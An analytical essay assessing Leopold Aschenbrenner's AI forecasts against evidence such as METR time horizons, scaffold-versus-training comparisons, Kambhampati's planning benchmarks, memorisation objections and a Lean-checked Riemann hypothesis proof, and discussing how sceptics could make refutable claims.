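Aschenbrenner expects an agent that can work alone for weeks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. METR's estimates have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a model would reach a month's work ten to fifteen months after reaching 16 hours, which is still within 2027. The forecast is on schedule if the trend holds, but METR would need much longer tasks to confirm it.

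### A remote worker by the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner's standard for artificial general intelligence is a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on this. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings from its own models, so a sceptic may want someone else to repeat it.

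Writing 90% of the code is much less than doing 90% of the job. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic went about 1.6 times as fast with AI.

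Both figures can be right. If writing code takes three eighths of an engineer's time and AI makes that part instant, the engineer works 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 times as fast, because the other five eighths take as long as before. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A drop-in worker would also have to review code and decide what to build, and the 26% figure is the relevant one for judging whether AI can do that.

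There is much less evidence about other remote work. METR designed its tasks to capture the skills of software engineers and researchers, and Anthropic employs many of both. Neither source shows how well an agent would do as a bookkeeper or an insurance claims handler, but Aschenbrenner's forecast covers basically every job that people can do remotely.

He also thought that fitting AI into companies might take longer than unhobbling it, so if few firms employ such agents at the end of 2027, a defender can say that the ability exists but firms are slow to adopt it. To settle the question, someone would have to give agents a sample of real remote jobs, with the access and documents a new employee gets, and have the usual managers judge the results.

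Others have scored the whole essay. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, rated three of the essay's major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The prediction it rated wrong was that open-source models would fade. The author also listed what evidence would reverse each verdict. But AI wrote part of that scorecard, and Claude did most of the grading in an earlier one, *How did Leopold do?*, so neither is equivalent to scoring by a panel of judges.

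### Trading thinking time for training

Aschenbrenner's most quantitative forecast about unhobbling concerns thinking time. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, the equivalent of a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be four orders of magnitude more. He guessed at the effect of that increase using a result from Jones (2021), who trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. If something similar held for language models, he wrote, four orders of magnitude more thinking might equal about three more of training.

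Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a less generous rate in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He takes 1,000 times more thinking to be worth 100 times more training compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude of thinking for each order of magnitude of training compute. The two rates differ by less than they seem to.

| Exchange rate | What 10,000 times more thinking is worth in training compute |
|---|---|
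| Jones's Hex result, taken exactly (1.2 to 1) | About 2,200 times |
| Aschenbrenner's rounded figure (4 to 3) | 1,000 times |
| Ord's rate (1.5 to 1) | About 460 times |

Even the lowest figure exceeds the hundredfold increase that Ord counts as one step in the GPT series. But the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ord's rate is also based partly on Jones's board game results, along with an estimate from Epoch AI.

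Ord also shows where the trade runs out. On many tests that need reasoning, 100 times more thinking takes a model from about 20% to about 80%. On others the score levels off sooner, and then further thinking is worth nothing at any exchange rate. METR may have seen something like this when it quadrupled the token limit for Claude Code. At Ord's rate, four times the thinking should equal about 2.5 times the training compute, but the time horizon barely moved. (A higher limit matters only if the model uses it, so this is weak evidence.)

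The conversion from tokens to human time has done worse. Aschenbrenner's table equates millions of tokens with several months of a person's work. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Claude Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and finished in under ten minutes. Each task is a single fix to existing software, which is far less than months of work. Much of that total probably comes from the model rereading its own history at every step.

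Thinking time seems to have sped up progress, as Aschenbrenner expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But o1 came out five months after April 2024, so either something else also contributed or the estimated date of the acceleration is wrong.

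Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. More thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, and the reinforcement learning that teaches it to think scales badly. Ord estimated that raising a model's score on a typical test from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much of this training. With the easy gains nearly used up, Ord expected less progress from adding compute. Progress hasn't slowed in the fourteen months since, but compute may not be the reason.

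### Better models or fewer hobbles?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in ability. According to his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

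Aschenbrenner estimated that training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with 10^26 operations therefore used 2.5 to 12.5 times as much compute. His trend of half an order of magnitude a year would have given about 30 times as much after three years. So most of these models used less raw compute than he expected but still became very capable.

That isn't necessarily evidence for unhobbling, because Aschenbrenner puts algorithms that make better base models in a separate category. Kaplan's post also reports that pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Base models have therefore improved, so part of the progress since 2024 is not unhobbling. We can't tell from the loss how large that part is, because it leaves out everything that happens in the second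 stage of training.

Scaffolds contributed less than many people expected in 2023, at least for software. SWE-bench's maintainers run a leaderboard on which every model runs in the same simple loop, with a command line and no special tools. By September 2026, three models had scored over 96% there, led by Opus 5 at 97.0%. On Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-4o had scored 29.8% on the same benchmark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 38%. The two leaderboards use different scaffolds, and some newer models had probably seen some of the tasks in training. But GPT-4o's score varied by only about ten points between two public scaffolds, so most of the gap must come from how developers trained the newer models.

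It may be impossible to divide the credit exactly between models and scaffolds. Suppose an old model scores 10% in an old scaffold and 15% in a new one, while a new model scores 40% and 80%. The new scaffold adds 5 points to the old model's score and 40 to the new model's, so nobody can say how much of the 70-point rise is due to the scaffold. Real models and scaffolds also interact. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 read files as images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent, and they concluded that the effects of models and scaffolds "are not cleanly separable". Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit the result. They also had too little data over time to say whether scaffolds have improved.

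Success would therefore support Aschenbrenner's forecast but not his claim that the raw intelligence was mostly there in GPT-4. He thought the remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model, as well as the new kind of training that he mentions in a footnote, so the forecast could come true even if GPT-4 had lacked the ability completely.

### An old model in a new scaffold

Researchers could test the GPT-4 of 2023, with its weights unchanged, in the best scaffold of 2026 on the tasks that new models do well. They could also test the new models in a bare scaffold from 2023. If GPT-4 closes most of the gap with the new models, it had much more ability than anybody saw at the time. If it stays near its old score while the new models do well even in the bare scaffold, most of the ability came from training.

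Nobody seems to have published this experiment in full. The closest thing is a comparison METR made when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a newer framework called Inspect. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
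| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 both had statistically significant drops in task scores in the newer software. Switching software changed results by at most a factor of about 1.5, while the models differ from each other by a factor of 30 or more. METR also tested two versions of GPT-4 on an enlarged set of tasks, and their estimates fell to about 3.5 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and chance.

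This is only modest evidence against a large hidden ability in those models. METR was checking that its results held after the move, not trying to get the most out of GPT-4o. Inspect is also a framework for running tests, and it hasn't had the years of tuning that Claude Code has. A fair attempt would also have to adapt the scaffold to the old model, which again raises the question of how many hours of work to allow. GPT-4 could take in 32,000 tokens at its release, so a scaffold designed for much more would have to summarise constantly.

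The experiment is also getting harder to run as companies withdraw old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available, and it tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 shortly before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI could still run the test if it has kept the weights. Anyone can run a version of it on Llama 3, Meta's open model from 2024, which can still be downloaded.

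A related comparison keeps the base model fixed and changes only the post-training. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If that is right, METR's figures show how much the extra training added. On the enlarged set of tasks, GPT-4o managed about 5 minutes, o3 about two hours and GPT-5 about three and a half hours, an increase of about fortyfold on what was, by this account, a 2024 base model.

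Aschenbrenner had guessed that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough, and the fortyfold increase is the best evidence for his guess. But the amount didn't stay small. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning may have added about 1% to the cost of training o1 and about 10% for o3, and by July 2025 xAI was showing a chart in which Grok 4 had received as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord puts the total increase at roughly a millionfold. A model that needs that much practice learns a good deal from it, so it is a stretch to say that the practice merely released an ability. The base model may also have changed. The commenter on LessWrong reads the published loss curves as a sign that both companies keep pre-training their base models after the first version.

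### The doubters of 2024

Soon after the essay came out, a user of AI coding tools asked on a forum whether the step from chatbot to agent was as small as Aschenbrenner made it sound. Longer context had helped less than the user expected, because models lost track of what they were doing. The user argued that vastly more tokens would help only if models stayed on track, and that the essay's plan for this was a single sentence about a small amount of reinforcement learning. The user also thought the new kind of training mentioned in a footnote hardly sounded trivial.

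In December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, the writer added a note conceding that Aschenbrenner seemed to have known more than he could say, and that extra thinking time could turn into reasoning. The writer's doubt about timing was wrong by a wide margin. The doubt about the footnote looks more justified, because closing the gap took a great deal of the new training.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) went further, arguing under the heading "'Unhobbling' isn't enough" that models can't reason and that tools and chain of thought wouldn't change this. A model with web access still has to judge which information is right, and a model that breaks a problem into steps still has to pick the right steps. As evidence, Kannegieter cited that GPT-4 didn't exceed 10% accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43% on the ARC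 puzzles, compared with 84% for people.

The puzzles were a good test of the argument, and the results have counted against it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a much later test in the same series, with only the standard harness, and models choose their own steps well enough to work for hours. But Kannegieter also wrote that scale alone would not bring artificial general intelligence within three years "without additional innovation". Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was such an innovation, and Aschenbrenner had listed it as the next unhobbling.

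## Is the sceptics' claim any easier to refute?

Kannegieter's argument about reasoning was testable because it included claims about what models couldn't do. One model that does X refutes "language models cannot do X", but no number of failures can refute "some add-on would let this model do X". Sceptics who make the first kind of claim risk being proven wrong, as several have been, while many believers in latent ability avoid that risk.

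In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, could do sums like this the same year. Some readers have since suggested that Bender and Koller must have meant something narrower, because a model could memorise the sum. They may be right, but then the claim is about how a model gets the answer, and a correct answer no longer refutes it.

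### Blocks on a table

Planning is a better example, because Kambhampati's group published its claim, its test and the later scores. A planner is given a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions, and has to find a sequence of them that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the simplest of the group's test domains, coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the planner has to build a particular stack. It can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A program can check any plan by following it step by step.

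In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each, described in plain English with one worked example. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, but averaged only about 12% across all the domains. The researchers then replaced the names of the actions and objects in the Blocksworld problems with misleading words. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%. With random strings for names, it fell to 2%.

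They also tried two remedies that a proponent of unhobbling might suggest. Having GPT-4 write out its reasoning raised its score only from 34.3% to 35.6% on the plain Blocksworld problems and from 4.3% to 9% on the disguised ones. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved examples raised its score from 1% to about 20%. People did much better on the plain problems than any of the models.

A year later, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, stated the general claim that language models cannot plan or check their own plans "by themselves". They compared people who expect better prompts to change this with alchemists who thought that chemistry could become nuclear physics. They argued, in part, that a model can't be working the answer out, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. In a footnote, they replied that letting the model write out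 its steps first, or training it on step-by-step examples, changes the nature of the prompt or the training. The claim was therefore narrower than the paper's subtitle, "LLMs Can't Plan", suggests.

The group kept testing new models, and by September 2024 the best ordinary one, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems. No ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. A defender of GPT-4 might have blamed the odd vocabulary, and the researchers tested that explanation by giving GPT-4 a translation of the disguised words. Its score rose only to 10%, so the vocabulary could not explain most of its failures.

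### How the group revised its claim

Then OpenAI released o1-preview. Within about a week, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the disguise used new random strings, which the model can't have seen in training, it solved 37.3%; earlier models had scored about zero. A fuller study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that it also solved 94% of problems about delivering packages, and 52% with the names disguised.

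The group called this a "quantum improvement" and changed its view. It now held that earlier models retrieve something close to an answer they have seen, while o1 is an "approximate reasoner". Because the group put o1 in a new category, the large reasoning model, the title of the September paper could still deny that language models plan.

The group had some grounds for moving the successful model into another category, though the move looks like an ad hoc rescue. OpenAI had presented o1 as the start of a new series, and the footnote in the position paper had already treated step-by-step training as a separate case. An ordinary model that solved the disguised problems would still refute the narrower claim. But that claim implies much less about the future of AI than the original seemed to. The group's best guess was that o1 is a modified GPT-4o with extra reinforcement learning. If so, further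 training turned a model that couldn't plan into one that could, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner had expected.

The group also reported that o1-preview still solved only 23.6% of a set of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. Given 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote out a full, impossible plan for 54. Better models could overturn both findings. The group's other complaint was that o1 gives no guarantee that its plans are correct. No number of correct plans could answer that, because anything that sometimes makes mistakes, including a person, lacks such a guarantee.

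### Harder problems

The 600 problems had been public since 2022, and none needed more than 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and each prompt included a checklist of common mistakes and two examples from other domains. For comparison, the researchers ran leading planning programs with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

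| Problems | Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 small Blocksworld problems | GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| 600 small Blocksworld problems | o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| 360 new problems in eight domains | GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 360 new problems in eight domains | GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| 360 new problems in eight domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% |
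| 360 new problems in eight domains | Best conventional program | 65.0% | 65.0% |

So the claim that language models can't plan, in the sense that the 2023 test measured, is false unless "language model" excludes every model trained to reason. Sceptics can still make narrower claims. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested models on the separate steps of planning, such as listing which actions are possible in a given situation, and nearly all scored below 65%. Recent models also differ in how well they plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that, on a test set that included disguised problems, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without a planning add-on than with one.

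### Did the model memorise the answer?

A sceptic can accept that a model succeeded and still deny that it has the ability. The most common reply is that the model saw the answer in training. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports that the best models solved 63.4% of its problems, but raises the possibility that they recalled solutions from well-known domains instead of working them out.

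This is testable, because a model that depends on recall should do badly on new problems with unfamiliar names. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved problems to none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 245 to 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the new names, so it might have been using solutions it had learned for them. But it never recognised the other four, and its total there fell only from 141 to 134. In the four it recognised, the total fell from 104 to 97, so recognising a domain didn't noticeably help.

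*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) disguises Blocksworld more subtly, by turning it into a problem about graphs. Gemini 3 Pro still found very efficient plans but did somewhat worse, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar framing. A sceptic will say that planning ability means coping with new framings. The researchers could test their explanation by giving the model a few graph problems for practice.

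One version of the memorisation reply can't be refuted. "The answer was somewhere in the training data, in some form" is an existential claim, like "some prompt would work". If people search and find nothing, the sceptic can say the text was in another language or worded differently. A sceptic who retreats to this version loses the logical advantage of the original claim.

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel blames this difficulty on the people who announce discoveries by AI. Companies keep their training data closed, and because they keep updating their models, even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Researchers seldom publish their full conversations with the model, which would show how much they contributed, and they rarely report failed attempts. For a discovery to count as scientifically valid, Mossel wants public access to the training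 code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the complete record of prompts and answers.

Those records would settle many arguments about how a model reached its answer. But outsiders can refute some claims of discovery without them, as one of Mossel's own examples shows. In 2023, a study credited Google DeepMind's system GNoME with finding 2.2 million new crystal structures. Chemists later showed, without needing the training data, that a significant portion were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Anyone who says a model merely retrieved its answer also needs evidence, which is just as hard to get when the training data are closed.

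### A proof nobody had

Some successes can't have come from retrieval because the answer didn't exist yet. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

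According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took about a day to confirm the proof. They checked that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks, listed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These tests would almost certainly have exposed a wrong proof, and none of them required Claude's training data.

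PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes Kambhampati as writing in April 2025 that neither ordinary language models nor reasoning models can go beyond humanity's "knowledge closure", as true discoveries require. If that closure is everything people have already written down, the proof refutes the claim. But in logic, the closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Every correct proof from accepted axioms lies inside that closure, so on this reading no mathematical result could count against the claim.

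Claude built on published ideas, as mathematicians do. Alessandro Masullo was also working on an unpublished proof, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Masullo's approach as distinct and, by his own account, far from ready.

### How much did the human do?

The other common reply gives the credit to the person writing the prompts. People had the same worry about Clever Hans, whose questioners knew the right number of taps. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati himself noted that steering a model this way becomes doubtful when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it. Alpöge did not know the proof, so he can't have led Claude to it the way the questioners led Hans. But as an expert he could tell which ideas were promising, and Lean could check the results.

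Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, divides the credit between himself and Claude. He writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he found the right situation in which to apply them to the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested how many times to repeat a certain construction, which was one of the central choices in the argument.

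In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He points to Alpöge's months of guidance, and to Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Both clearly helped, but that doesn't show that Claude would have failed without them. The best evidence for his view is Anthropic's report in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, and had produced a lesser result on the same subject as a by-product. The comparison is rough, though, because mathematicians and AI models found several of the relevant ideas between August and November.

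Repeating the experiment without Alpöge would be hard now that the proof is public. Testers would need a model whose training ended before 20 November, with no internet access and a similar budget. It would be easier to choose problems that are still open and publish the prompts.

Some records of this kind already exist. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains a transcript of three and a half hours of the August work by one Claude agent. Another copy of Claude wrote the agent's instructions. The agent found that the suggested route did not work and reached its result by another. The transcript leaves out the model's private thinking and covers only part of a larger session, so it meets Mossel's demand only partly. Also in August, a team at Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took eleven days, and people contributed occasional encouragement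 and advice about priorities but no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this run is evidence against the reply about the prompter but not against the reply about memory.

If a model solved an open problem with a published prompt, that would count against both. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A single prompt can still contain a good idea, so readers need to see the prompt.

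Unpublished work complicates matters further, because a model could have picked it up from another user. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with OpenAI's Codex had informed the company's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. His question is not evidence that they had, but this form of the memorisation reply is testable because OpenAI could show what data its system had access to.

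### Excusing people but not machines

A sceptic can also say that whatever the model did wasn't real reasoning. Evidence could refute this if the sceptic explained what real reasoning would make possible. Marcus comes close to doing so. He compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat that he thinks won't carry over to much else, and expects AI to help less in fields where nobody can check answers formally. Results in medicine and business will show whether he is right. But if no performance would count as real reasoning, the sceptic's claim is as unfalsifiable as the claim that every model has hidden raw intelligence.

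Sceptics often set a standard for real reasoning that people don't meet either. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated picture of human thinking, and critics of AI can fall into it too. We blame tiredness or haste when a person miscounts or forgets a step, but we may conclude from the same mistake that a model never understood the task. Andrew Wiles needed Richard Taylor's help to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody concluded that Wiles couldn't do mathematics. A similar question arises in linguistics about the distinction between competence and performance, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) argues that it may be premature to use that distinction to dismiss language models.

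The same excuses should apply to a model if it too does better once the obstacle is gone, but the planning studies show how hard it is to compare people and models fairly. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on the simplest domain, so their study doesn't show how far disguised names would lower a human score. They could find out by giving people problems full of random strings.

### A sceptic's claim that could lose

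Sceptics could base a refutable claim on *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026), which tested models on a simplified version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The models got consistently worse once a puzzle needed more than 25 moves, and Monti et al. suggest that extra thinking time alone may not fix this. A sceptic who agrees could write: "Before the end of 2027, no language model will solve at least 50 of 100 new puzzles of this kind that need 100 moves or more, without running code or using an outside checker."

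To make the claim refutable, the sceptic would have to count reasoning models as language models and let opponents choose the model, the thinking time and any prompt that doesn't contain solutions. A program would check the answers. Opponents could then search as widely as they liked for a counterexample, and a universal claim is valuable because it can be refuted in this way.

The rules would also have to allow for luck. A model that solves 40% of such puzzles on average has about a 2.7% chance of solving 50 or more out of 100. If twenty teams each tried once with a model that good, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one reached 50. The sceptic could fairly require any team that passes to pass again on 100 new puzzles, which would cut the chance of a lucky refutation to about 1.5%. If a model passed both times, the sceptic would have to concede that it can do the task, and couldn't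 reply that it hadn't really planned.
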